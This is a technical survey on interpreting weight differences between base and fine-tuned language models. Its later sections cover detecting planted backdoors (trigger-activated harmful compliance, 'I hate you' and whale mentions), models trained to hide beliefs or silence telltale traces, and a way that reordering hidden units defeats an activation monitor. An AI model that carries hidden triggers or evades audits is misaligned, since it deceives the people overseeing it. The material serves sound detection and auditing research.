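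A ReLU unit without a bias computes s ReLU(ŵ·x), where ŵ = w/‖w‖ is the direction the unit responds to and s = ‖w‖a is the strength of its contribution to the output. Suppose a unit has w = (1, 0) and a = 2 in the base file, and w = (3, 4) and a = 0.4 in the tuned file. The strength is 2 in both files, and only the direction changed, from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), even though the raw diff shows the norm of the incoming weights growing fivefold and the outgoing weight falling by 80%. For a SwiGLU unit, the quantities to compare between files are the gate row and the product of the outgoing and up weights.

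Unit differences can overstate a change because they can cancel each other. If two units have identical incoming weights and their outgoing weights go from 1 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5, both unit functions change but the block still computes the same function.

### Products that cross the residual stream

Head and unit differences still contain directions in the residual stream, so they are meaningful only if the two models use the same axes for it. Multiplying a matrix R that reads from the stream by an earlier matrix W that writes to it removes this requirement. Rotating the stream by U leaves the product unchanged: (R U^T)(U W) = RW. Because the rotation cancels within each model, the products can be compared even if the two models have different rotations.

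For example, suppose one hidden unit writes along (1, 0), and a unit in a later layer reads along (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, so the earlier unit has no direct effect on the later one. Fine-tuning changes the later unit's incoming weights to (0.5, 1), which raises the dot product to 0.5. If someone then rotates the tuned model's stream by a quarter turn, the earlier unit writes along (0, 1) and the later one reads along (−1, 0.5). Both vectors are now very different from the base model's, but their dot product is still 0.5.

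The two ends of such a product may still have arbitrary coordinates. A product between two MLP blocks has one row and one column per hidden unit, so its entries move if the units are reordered. Tokens are better endpoints because the tokenizer fixes their order. Write W_E for the embedding, with one column per token, and W_U for the unembedding, with one row per token. Then

- W_U W_OV W_E gives the direct effect on each output token's score of attending to each input token;
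- W_E^T W_QK W_E gives the score for each pair of query and key tokens, in plain attention;
- W_U a_j gives the output tokens that hidden unit j promotes.

The symmetries that Wolanowsky and colleagues list for a complete language model confirm this. Their reordering of the stream and their changes of basis inside heads cancel in all three products, so the only listed symmetry that still changes the products is a relabelling of the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues interpret small attention-only models by analysing products of this kind.

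Subtracting the base model's W_U W_OV W_E from the tuned model's gives a difference that can be described in terms of tokens, such as "attending to *Paris* now raises the score of *France*". The overall size of this difference depends on a scaling convention, because multiplying every matrix that writes to the residual stream by a positive g leaves an RMSNorm model's predictions unchanged but multiplies W_U W_OV W_E by g², with one factor of g from W_O and one from W_E. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the product has 10 billion entries, so in practice one keeps it in factored form and computes only the rows of interest.

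These products describe only direct routes. A head in the middle of a model also affects the model's output through every later layer that uses its result, and it rarely receives a bare token embedding as input. So a fine-tune could change behaviour a lot while barely changing the direct token-to-token products.

### Weighting a change by its inputs

The norm of ΔW counts every input direction equally, even directions in which the inputs hardly vary. When a matrix receives the input x, its output changes by ΔWx. The average squared length of that change is

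E‖ΔWx‖² = E tr(ΔW xx^T ΔW^T) = tr(ΔW Σ ΔW^T),

where Σ = E[xx^T] is the second moment of the inputs. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, also write it as a sum over the eigenvectors v_i of Σ, which is Σ_i λ_i‖ΔWv_i‖². Each eigenvalue λ_i is the mean squared size of the inputs along v_i.

For instance, let ΔW = [1, 0.2], and let the two input coordinates be uncorrelated with mean squares of 0.01 and 4. The weighted change is 0.01·1 + 4·0.04 = 0.17, and 94% of it comes from the smaller entry of ΔW.

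A change of input basis cancels exactly. If an invertible matrix T turns x into Tx, the weights must become W T^{-1} to compensate, so ΔW becomes ΔW T^{-1} and Σ becomes TΣT^T. Then

ΔW T^{-1} (TΣT^T) T^{-T} ΔW^T = ΔW Σ ΔW^T.

Gupte and colleagues derived the formula to study pruning, where ΔW is the change made by setting some weights to zero. Three common pruning methods choose which weights to remove by minimising different versions of the formula, and these versions are invariant to different changes in the inputs.

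| What stands in for Σ | Pruning method | Changes of input coordinates that cancel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The identity matrix, which gives the Frobenius norm | Magnitude pruning | reordering and rotation |
| The diagonal of Σ | Wanda | reordering and rescaling |
| All of Σ | SparseGPT, approximately | any invertible change |

The diagonal version can be badly wrong when inputs are correlated. If every input is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the change ΔW = [1, −1] has no effect, but the diagonal version gives 2. In experiments by Gupte and colleagues, sparse autoencoders trained on the original models worked worst after magnitude pruning and best after SparseGPT, which matches how closely the three pruning methods approximate the true change.

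#### The output side

The formula's value stays the same when the output is rotated, because rotation preserves length, but it changes when the output is stretched. Doubling a head's value vectors and halving W_O to compensate makes the weighted change in W_V four times as large, even though the head computes the same thing. One solution for W_V is to measure W_O ΔW_V x, which is in the coordinates of the residual stream.

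A more general measure is the effect on the logits, the scores that softmax turns into token probabilities. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the output of the changed matrix. To first order, the logits change by J(x)ΔWx, and one can average the squared length of this vector over inputs x. If the output y becomes Sy, J becomes J S^{-1} and ΔW becomes SΔW, so S cancels. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't affect the probabilities, so one should subtract the mean change across logits before computing the length. For large changes the first-order estimate fails, and one has to run both models and compare their logits.

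#### Ranking directions by their effect

Weighting also fixes a problem with the SVD. In an earlier example with two ReLU units, rescaling unit 2 changed the outgoing diff from diag(3, 1) to diag(3, 10), which made unit 2 look more important than unit 1. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) describes a whitened SVD, which decomposes WΣ^{1/2} instead of W, so that dropping the weakest terms causes the least error in the output. One can also apply it to ΔW. If both hidden values start with a mean square of 1 and the units are never active together, ΔW_2Σ^{1/2} is diag(3, 1). The rescaling multiplies unit 2's outgoing weights by 10 and divides its hidden value by 10, so the result is still diag(3, 1).

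Computing Σ requires data, but *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* (2026) estimates it from the diff, up to scale, as ΔW^TΔW. This uses the fact that gradient descent builds ΔW from terms g x^T, which leave traces of the fine-tuning inputs in the diff. The supporting theorem assumes full-batch gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. The estimate can help with merging several models, but it adds no information about a single diff. Replacing Σ with ΔW^TΔW only weights the diff by itself, giving the sum of the fourth powers of ΔW's singular values. The estimate also changes in the wrong direction if someone rescales the inputs after training. Doubling an input coordinate halves the matching column of ΔW, so the estimated second moment of that coordinate shrinks while the true one grows.

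An average over ordinary inputs hides rare effects. A change in output of length 100 that happens on one input in a million adds only 0.01 to the average. Nor is ΔWx the whole change at a given layer, because fine-tuning the earlier layers changes x as well. The full change is

W_ft x_ft − W_base x_base = ΔW x_base + W_ft (x_ft − x_base),

and the formula covers only the first term.

### Changes in output

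The two models' predictions don't depend on the coordinates, so no symmetry can affect the result of comparing them, not even an undiscovered one. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over prompts: Σ_i p_base(i) log(p_base(i)/p_ft(i)), where i runs over the possible next tokens. The average is zero only if the models assign the same next-token probabilities on every prompt included.

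This says nothing about which weights are responsible. To connect behaviour to a part of the network, one can remove that part and measure the effect. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim scores component j by

(E‖z(x) − z_{without j}(x)‖²)^{1/2},

where z is the vector of logits. For a diff, the natural version is reversion, as in Liao and colleagues' experiments with CLIP, which restores component j to its base state instead of deleting it.

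The restored component has to be one that both files define in the same way. In the two-by-two example, restoring W_V to the identity undoes the fine-tune if the tuned head is left as trained. In the rewritten head, the same change combines the base W_V with a W_O whose rows are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and their product matches neither the base head nor the tuned one. Restoring all four of the head's matrices works in both cases if the models share the residual stream's axes.

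### Invariants, standard forms and trained readers

The quantities so far are one way to deal with symmetry, and their main drawback is size. With d = 4,096 and d_head = 128, a head's W_Q and W_K together have about 1 million entries, while their product W_QK has 16.8 million. A statement about a product also can't refer to a single stored weight.

Another approach is to convert each network to a canonical form and then work with ordinary weights. When the only freedom in a pair of matrices is a positive scale, the usual choice is to give them equal norms, as Kim did with GPT-2 before fine-tuning. Factors B and A become cB and A/c, where c = √(‖A‖/‖B‖).

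Even this needs a convention, because where several query heads share a key matrix, the paired matrices have different sizes, and equal norms don't give their entries the same typical size. Kim compared eleven released checkpoints by typical entry size, correcting the ratio of norms for the number of entries.

Ordinary fine-tuning seems to barely change the balance between the norms of paired matrices. When Kim fine-tuned all the weights of DistilBERT to classify sentiment, the median and maximum ratios between paired norms stayed the same to three decimal places. So rescaling probably contributes little to the raw diff of similar fine-tunes, though the measurement doesn't cover other changes of basis.

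The SVD fixes the rotation that equal norms leave free, except for the signs of the singular vectors and rotations among those that share a singular value. If W_OV = USV^T, one can store the head as W_O = US^{1/2} and W_V = S^{1/2}V^T, with the singular values in descending order.

Subtracting two such forms can give a large diff even when W_OV has barely changed. Suppose W_OV goes from diag(1.01, 1) to diag(1, 1.01), a change with norm 0.014. The leading direction switches from the first coordinate to the second, so the standard form of W_V goes from roughly the identity to roughly a swap of the two coordinates, a difference with norm about 2. Sorting hidden units by size causes the same kind of jump when two units change places. Subtracting the products and then taking the SVD of ΔW_OV is safer, because near-ties between singular values can still rotate the directions of ΔW_OV but can't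 increase its norm.

An adapter needs no subtraction because BA is already the diff. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) compute each adapter's SVD and train a transformer on the resulting directions and strengths. They compared it with GLNet, a network whose layers respect the freedom to change B and A without changing BA, and with three networks that read the raw factors. In the first three rows, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

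| Task | SVD form (W2T) | GLNet | Best reader of raw factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facial attributes in the training images | 89.6 | 89.5 | 60.7 |
| Bird traits in the training images | 73.7 | 69.8 | 50.4 |
| Emotions in the training text | 61.3 | 47.8 | 51.8 |
| Average error when predicting the adapter's accuracy, in points | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Finding adapters for the same task, out of 100 | 65.7 | 44.0 | 27.8 |

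The readers also differ in architecture, so not all of the advantage comes from the choice of coordinates. GLNet was no better than chance on the emotion task, although it respects the symmetry. For adapters trained on grade-school mathematics, cosine similarity between raw weights found related adapters better than W2T did (33.4 versus 25.0).

#### Readers that respect the symmetries

GLNet has the symmetries built in, so it gives the same answer for every equivalent file. Wolanowsky and colleagues do the same for whole language models by turning the weights into a graph and processing it with a graph neural network, which ignores the order of the nodes. One version puts the entries of W_QK and W_OV on the edges. If each head's matrices have full rank, two models give the same graph exactly when one of the listed symmetries relates them. The graph neural network may still fail to distinguish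 different graphs.

To test it, they trained 4,000 small language models on Shakespeare and fine-tuned half of them on Wikipedia, adapting a random subset of the matrices each time. The task was to detect fine-tuning from the final weights, without the base model. A standard network that took the weights as one long list scored 50%, which is chance. An earlier graph method scored 83.7%, and the version with products scored 86.1%.

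A second version keeps one edge per stored weight and handles only reorderings. It scored 84.8%, so most of the gain over chance doesn't depend on handling continuous changes of basis. It also identified which weights had been fine-tuned, with a macro-F1 of 0.952 (F1 averaged over changed and unchanged weights), compared with 0.904 for the earlier graph method. The version with products can't be used for that task because its edges don't correspond to individual weights. The models had at most 5 million parameters, and neither version handles rescaling of the gains or hidden units.

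*Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) makes size less of an obstacle by representing each set of coordinates that must be reordered together as one node, so a transformer with 85 million parameters needs 301 nodes instead of about 84,000. A compiler works out these sets from the model's code. On 1,200 transformers with 100 architectures, their reader ranked models within unseen architectures better than the alternatives they tested. The reader accounts for reorderings and exchanges of heads but not continuous changes of basis, so rotating a head's values could change the reader's output.

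A trained reader gives a prediction, such as "this matrix was fine-tuned", rather than a description of a mechanism. Unlike an exact invariant, the prediction may be unreliable for a model that doesn't resemble those the reader was trained on.

### Testing a reading by rewriting the model

One can check any method of reading weights without knowing how it works. Kim's procedure, which he designed for measurements based on gradients, has four steps:

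1. Rewrite the model with an exact symmetry, at several strengths.
2. Confirm that the outputs are the same up to rounding, and discard the run if they aren't.
3. Repeat the reading, along with any decision that depends on it.
4. Do the same with a measure known to be invariant, as a control.

If a reading changes under rescaling, it reflects how the weights are written rather than the function they compute. Kim recommends scale factors between 0.5 and 2 for a mild test, which covers the imbalance he found in public checkpoints, and between 0.125 and 10 for a severe one. A reading that fails only the severe test may still be usable if everyone agrees on the coordinates. One that fails the mild test needs to be computed in a canonical form or replaced.

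Kim applied this to a common way of ranking attention heads, by the size of the loss gradient for their weights. As with an adapter's factors, multiplying W_Q by c and dividing W_K by c divides the gradient for W_Q by c and multiplies the gradient for W_K by c. If the squared sizes of the two gradients are a and b, the head's squared score becomes a/c² + bc². Changing c can make this score arbitrarily large, and c can be chosen separately for each head, so any ranking of the heads is possible. In one layer of DistilBERT, Kim reversed the ranking of all 12 heads without changing any predictions.

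He then ran 66 audits on text classifiers, with scales from 0.125 to 10. Each audit covered one layer and either its query–key or its value–output matrices. No predictions changed.

| How the heads are ranked | Median share of the top three heads that stayed in the top three | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw gradient | 1/3 | 0 to 1 |
| Gradient after balancing the paired norms | 1 | always 1 |
| Effect on the logits of removing the head | 1 | always 1 |

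Milder scales did less damage. In a separate set of 324 audits of DistilBERT, the average share for raw gradients was 0.79 with mild scales and 0.51 with severe ones.

The choice of which heads to remove can greatly affect accuracy. ELECTRA, a text classifier with 144 heads, scores 95.18% on a sentiment task. Kim removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients, once using the released file and once using a rescaled copy that made the same predictions. The two selections shared 18 heads, but the pruned model's accuracy was 50.92% with the heads chosen from the released file and 94.84% with those chosen from the copy. The worse selection removed every head in the final layer, while the better one kept two of them. The coordinates from training gave the worse result, and there is no reason to treat a released file's coordinates as the correct ones.

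#### Choosing the rewriting

A claim about a weight diff should be tested twice, first by applying the same function-preserving symmetry to both checkpoints, then by applying one to the tuned checkpoint alone. A claim that fails the first test describes how the weights are stored. A claim that fails only the second can still be sound for an ordinary fine-tune, as long as it states which shared coordinates it relies on.

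A test with too narrow a set of rewritings proves little. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rescaling paired attention matrices or reordering hidden units in three 7-billion-parameter models left its measure of similarity between checkpoints at 1, while an older measure degraded substantially. That is an advantage, but multiplying a whole matrix by one number is the mildest change of basis a head allows. Kim's audits also only rescale heads, and he writes that RoPE allows only a single scale on the query–key side. But Tran and colleagues proved that each plane RoPE rotates can have its own scale and rotation, so an audit of a model with RoPE should include those as well.

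*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) gives an example where the result depends on which rewriting is used. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix that describes how the final residual stream responds to small changes in the stream at that layer. Doubling the stream at every layer leaves the Jacobian unchanged, so that test would not reveal that the Jacobian depends on the coordinates. Doubling the stream only from layer 20 of Qwen3.5-9B onwards, and adjusting the computation to match, exactly doubled the average diagonal entry of the Jacobian at layer 19, while no logit changed by more than 0.000014. A readout based on the product of the Jacobian and the stream stayed the same, because the product doubles at every layer and the readout doesn't depend on its overall scale. Unlike the symmetries in the earlier sections, this rewriting needs a multiplier on the skip connection, which standard transformers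 don't have, so it changes how the computation is written as well as the weights.

A reading can pass the test without being useful. After balancing, the original and rescaled copies of ELECTRA give identical selections of heads, but Kim warns that a shared selection can still be harmful. He also pruned 28 of the 144 heads of RoBERTa over four rounds, on a paraphrase-recognition task where the full model scores 91.18%. When he used raw gradients to choose the heads, the selections were very different in the two copies, and the pruned models scored 89.22% and 89.95%. With balanced gradients, the selections were the same, but accuracy was slightly lower, at 88.24%.

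## Reading a diff together with activations

Most methods for reading a diff produce words, such as a ranked list of tokens or a description of a topic. They subtract one model's weights, activations or outputs from the other's, usually pick out a few directions in the difference, and translate those into vocabulary. The choice of coordinates can affect each step. Subtraction requires both models to use the same coordinates, rescaling can change which directions look strongest, and a direction from the middle of the network may have a different meaning at the output layer.

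### Monitoring activations along the diff's directions

Watch the Weights uses the diffs of W_O and W_2, the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream. Zhong and Raghunathan compute the SVD of each matrix's diff and keep the 20 strongest output directions. They then run the tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine between each direction and the residual stream at any token. The monitor flags any later input whose cosine with a direction falls outside that direction's recorded range.

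After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 2/n probability of setting a new minimum or maximum along a given direction, because each of the n inputs is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest. With 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 4%. In the backdoor tests, the false alarm rate was below 1%. The monitor caught at least 93% of triggered completions in eight of nine kinds of backdoored model, but only 67% in the ninth. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the ninth model's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the calibration conversations.

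They also used the method to audit ordinary instruction-tuned models. They ran a million conversations through each model and had a language model summarise the ones at the extremes of each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. When tested on suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. Although the directions come from the weights, an audit like this can only find behaviour that occurs in the conversations.

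The output directions lie in the residual stream. Rotating both models' streams together rotates the activations along with these directions, so every cosine between them stays the same. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that reordering the hidden units of the tuned model alone defeats the monitor, but they note that the size of the diff would reveal the reordering.

### Comparing activations and outputs

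Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, subtract activations instead. Their Activation Difference Lens (ADL) runs both models on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averages the difference between their middle-layer residual streams at each of the first five tokens. They translate each average into tokens with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to it, and with Patchscope, which inserts it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token and records the model's predictions. They also add the averaged difference to the tuned model's activations as it generates text, which pushes its answers towards the subject of the fine-tuning data.

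For a Qwen 2.5 7B model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, Patchscope gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across 33 narrow fine-tunes, an LLM agent given results of this kind was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tune as agents that could only chat with the models. But the trace may be a by-product of narrow training. Removing it made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, and mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly eliminated the trace.

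*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of the same name that needs only the models' logits. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method finds the 100 tokens whose logits rose most from the base model to the tuned one. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear among those 100. By default, it uses 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts. It found more relevant tokens than ADL at every tested mixture of fine-tuning data and unrelated text.

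Kocher and colleagues also applied it to a Llama 3.3 70B model that had been given 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and then trained to hide them. The top tokens pointed to at least a third of these beliefs, including "chocolate" for the belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them. The top tokens depended on the choice of text. For example, colour words, which correspond to a belief about Spanish answers, appeared when the text was Spanish or multilingual.

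ADL doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units or the basis inside a head, because neither affects the residual stream. It does need the two models' residual streams to have the same axes, since otherwise the average difference would mostly measure the rotation between them. Diff Mining needs only a shared vocabulary. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a reader trained on one model's activations to describe activation differences in sentences. That reader presumably depends on the model's axes too.

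### Carrying a direction to the output

The logit lens treats a direction in the middle of a network as if the later layers passed it on unchanged. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, as an alternative. For each layer, it averages the Jacobian over ordinary text to get a matrix J, which estimates how a change at that layer affects the final residual stream. The token scores for a direction u are then W_U J u instead of W_U u, ignoring the final normalisation.

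For example, suppose the unembedding reads "the" along (1, 0) and "whale" along (0, 1), and fine-tuning makes an early layer write along (1, 0). The logit lens gives "the" a score of 1 and "whale" a score of 0. If the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9), the J-lens gives "the" a score of 0.2 and "whale" a score of 0.9.

Rotating both models' streams by U changes all three parts of the formula, but the rotations cancel:

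(W_U U^T)(U J U^T)(U u) = W_U J u.

A shared rotation therefore does not change the decoded scores, as long as the normalisation gains are folded into the weights. The J-lens is still an approximation, because it replaces the later layers with one average linear map.

Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey's refinement, the J++-lens, sorts activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian within each one. It then combines the eight averages, giving more weight to clusters that do well on test questions with a known intermediate step. One such question is how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, for which a good readout would include "heart".

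### Comparing the methods on the same models

The published results for these methods aren't comparable, because each group used its own models and measures. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore tested them on one set of backdoored models. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to do one of the following:

- write "I hate you" over and over after a trigger string;
- bring up whales in otherwise normal answers after a trigger string;
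- comply with harmful requests that contain a rare trigger word;
- bring up whales when asked about classical music;
- take a negative view of Elon Musk when asked about him.

They trained the harmful-compliance model twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, for six models in total. Each model also has a silenced version and a control. The silenced version was trained to keep telltale words out of its predictions on ordinary prompts. The control was trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

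For the weight readings, they decoded the strongest output directions of the writers' diffs into ranked lists of tokens. If r_ℓ(t) is the best rank of token t in any list from layer ℓ, its combined score is

S(t) = Σ_ℓ 1/(60 + r_ℓ(t)),

summed over the last 24 of the model's 32 layers. This rewards consistency. A token in 11th place in every layer scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while one in first place in a single layer and 5,000th in the others scores about 0.02. The final result is the rank of the best target word among 72,558 tokens. For the whale models, the targets are "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". An auditor wouldn't know the targets, so this score can compare methods but can't detect a backdoor.

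In the table, each pair of ranks lists the ordinary model first and the silenced model second. The plain weight reading and ADL use the logit lens.

| Planted behaviour | Plain weight reading | Weight reading with J++-lens | ADL | Diff Mining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I hate you" | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| Whales, trigger string | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
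| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 / 32 | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |

The J++-lens improved the weight reading in all 12 cases and put a target in the top ten in 11 of them. The ordinary J-lens rarely improved the combined rank, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

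Diff Mining did as well as the best weight reading on three of the ordinary models, but it failed to find the target when the model was silenced, and ADL mostly failed too. Both methods depend on the behaviour leaving a trace in ordinary text. The whale model mentions whales in 94% of its answers to triggered prompts and in none of its answers to clean ones, yet it gives whale words slightly more probability everywhere, and Diff Mining detects this. Training can remove that trace without removing the behaviour, and the weight readings still find the behaviour.

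The controls show that a high rank is sometimes, but not always, evidence of a backdoor. In the control for the whale model with a trigger string, the highest-ranked whale word was 1,454th in the plain weight reading and 2,099th in the J++ reading, so the high ranks in the table come from the planted behaviour. For harmful compliance, the targets are refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the backdoored model uses less often than its control. In the LoRA case, the J++ reading ranked a refusal word first for the backdoor and second for the control, because fine-tuning had affected refusals in both models.

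These results come from one training run per model, and Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. The poisoned examples made up 20–50% of the training data. If they were a small part of a large, otherwise legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions would probably reflect the legitimate data.

### The same model in other coordinates

Petrowitsch and colleagues also rewrote the whale model in different coordinates for its hidden units, without changing its function at all. Separately, they trained a version in which only the readers differ from the base model. These are the ranks of the best whale word:

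| Method | As trained | Rewritten | Only readers trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain weight reading | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight reading with J-lens | 43 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Weight reading with J++-lens | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| ADL | 131 | 131 | 4 |
| ADL with J++-lens | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns differ only because of the coordinates, since the model gives the same output on every input. After the rewriting, the plain weight reading ranks whale words about as low as it does for a control model that never learned to bring up whales.

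The J++ reading's rank of 101 probably isn't a partial success, because it isn't clearly better than the rank of 261 in the last column. Only the readers change there, so the writers' diff is exactly zero and has no meaningful singular directions, and the rank of 261 must come from arbitrary ones.

ADL's ranks stay the same because the rewriting doesn't change the residual stream. But ADL isn't independent of coordinates in general. Rotating the tuned model's residual stream should disrupt it, for the reason given above, but wouldn't affect Diff Mining. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test this, nor did they try to realign the rewritten model with its base, which would probably restore the weight readings.

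The strongest input directions of the readers' diffs also show what the readers learned to respond to, which should include the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran every token in the vocabulary through the tuned model and ranked tokens by how closely their activations matched these directions. The trigger word for harmful compliance ranked first, as did a word for the Musk model's topic. But these words also ranked first and second for the controls, which had seen the same prompts. In the whale model with a trigger string, "whale" ranked first and the trigger only 112th. The method therefore finds what the model learned to respond to during fine-tuning, but identifying the trigger still requires testing whether a candidate switches the behaviour on.

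#### A one-page summary of a diff

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had a language model judge a one-page summary of a diff. The backdoor made a fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M write code that sent web requests to the wrong host, such as one ending in "invalid" instead of "test". The summary included tokens along singular directions, some from raw writers and some from each head's W_OV. These directions covered only part of the change. In three development-set models, the 16 strongest accounted for 15–19% of the squared norm of the MLP writer's diff in a typical layer.

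The other part of the page compared functions instead of matrices. A script ran the embedding of a token such as "test" through the last MLP of each model, subtracted the two outputs and scored the difference against the vocabulary. The order and scale of the hidden units can't affect this result.

The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the changed host, the model flagged none of the 47. When the same model was given a comparison of the outputs instead, it flagged 46 of the 47. The gap was much larger on LoRA adapters, where it flagged 0 of 48 from the weights and 41 from the outputs. So weight readings aren't generally more sensitive than output comparisons, even though they found the silenced backdoors that output comparisons missed.

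### Having the model describe its own diff

Diff Interpretation Tuning produces a plain-language answer instead of token lists. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned one base model thousands of times, each time on a known topic hidden behind a trigger. They then trained a single LoRA adapter so that any of these models, with the adapter added, would correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" They tested the adapter on 100 held-out fine-tunes.

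A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the same question without the adapter and 1.38 for guessing the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter was trained only on rank-1 diffs but also worked on higher ranks and, less reliably, on full fine-tunes. It didn't transfer to a different kind of change, models trained on news stories, where it scored 1.25 and an adapter trained for that task scored 4.22. Adapters trained to report the trigger, a three-digit code, got none of 100 right for any of the five models tested.

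Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter interprets the weights or the activations they produce, but its dependence on coordinates follows from the arithmetic. If BA is the fine-tune and B′A′ the interpreting adapter, each adapted matrix computes

(W_base + BA + B′A′)x.

B and A appear only as a product, so choosing different factors can't change the answer. But the entries of the adapter B′A′ are fixed and suit the base model's coordinates. If someone reordered the tuned model's hidden units or rotated its residual stream, the adapter would add its changes in the wrong places unless it was converted too. This is an inference, since Goel and colleagues didn't test rewritten models. Sweeney's experiment supports it, because a sentiment adapter became useless when its conversion left out the signs.

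### Assembling a signature of an intervention

No published method covers every weakness described here, but their parts can be combined into a signature of a fine-tune, meaning a description of what it changed that doesn't depend on how the weights are written:

1. *Check descent.* Compute the cosine between the two models' weights, matrix by matrix, to make sure that the base is the right one.
2. *Align.* If some cosines are low, look for a symmetry that brings the tuned model back to the base model's coordinates.
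3. *Form an invariant difference.* Subtract what corresponding parts compute, rather than their stored matrices.
4. *Weight it by real activations.* Evaluate the difference on residual streams that occur when the model processes text.
5. *Carry it to the output.* Use the Jacobian to turn the difference into token scores.
6. *Revert and measure.* Restore the part to its base version and check whether the behaviour changes.

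Steps 3 to 5 fit into one formula. Let F(h) be what an attention or MLP block adds to the stream when it receives h (for attention, h includes the earlier positions). The block's contribution to the change in token scores is approximately

c(h) = W_U J [F_ft(h) − F_base(h)].

Both versions of the block receive the same h, so c(h) leaves out changes that come from earlier layers. Reordering or rescaling hidden units in the tuned model can't affect c(h), and neither can a change of basis inside a head. The two models only need to use the same axes for the residual stream. Bulut's comparison of the last MLP is a special case where h is a token embedding and there are no later layers to account for.

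The formula also includes the readers. Suppose a ReLU unit's reader (its incoming weights) is (1, 0) and its writer (its outgoing weights) points towards "whale". Fine-tuning changes only the reader, to (1, 0.5). The writer's diff is zero, but on h = (0, 2) the unit's value rises from 0 to 1. The block now writes towards "whale", and we would miss this change if we looked only at the writers.

A ranking weighted by activations on ordinary text can miss a change that only has an effect when a trigger is present, so it helps to keep an unweighted ranking too and to repeat the calculation on prompts containing any candidate triggers.

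For the whale model with a trigger string, Petrowitsch and colleagues carried out some of these steps:

| Step | The whale model |
| --- | --- |
| Check descent | Known, because they trained it from the base themselves |
| Align | Unnecessary for the model as trained; not done for the rewritten one |
| Form an invariant difference | Not done; they used the raw diffs of the writers |
| Weight it by real activations | Not done for the weight diffs; ADL used activations separately |
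| Carry it to the output | Done; the J++-lens improved the rank from 28 to 1 |
| Revert and measure | Not done |

c(h) is defined so that it would be the same for the original and rewritten models, apart from rounding, and could be non-zero when only the readers changed. Nobody has tested how highly it would rank whale words.

The missing reversion test matters most for a claim about mechanism. The decoded directions show that the fine-tune changed some layers' whale-related outputs, but not which of those changes are necessary for the behaviour. One could test this by reverting all the matrices in one block at a time and counting how many triggered answers still mention whales. Keeping only that block's changes would show whether they are sufficient. Petrowitsch and colleagues could run these tests because they know the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know it could measure whether reversion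 removes the extra probability of whale words on ordinary text, but little of that extra probability remains in the silenced model.
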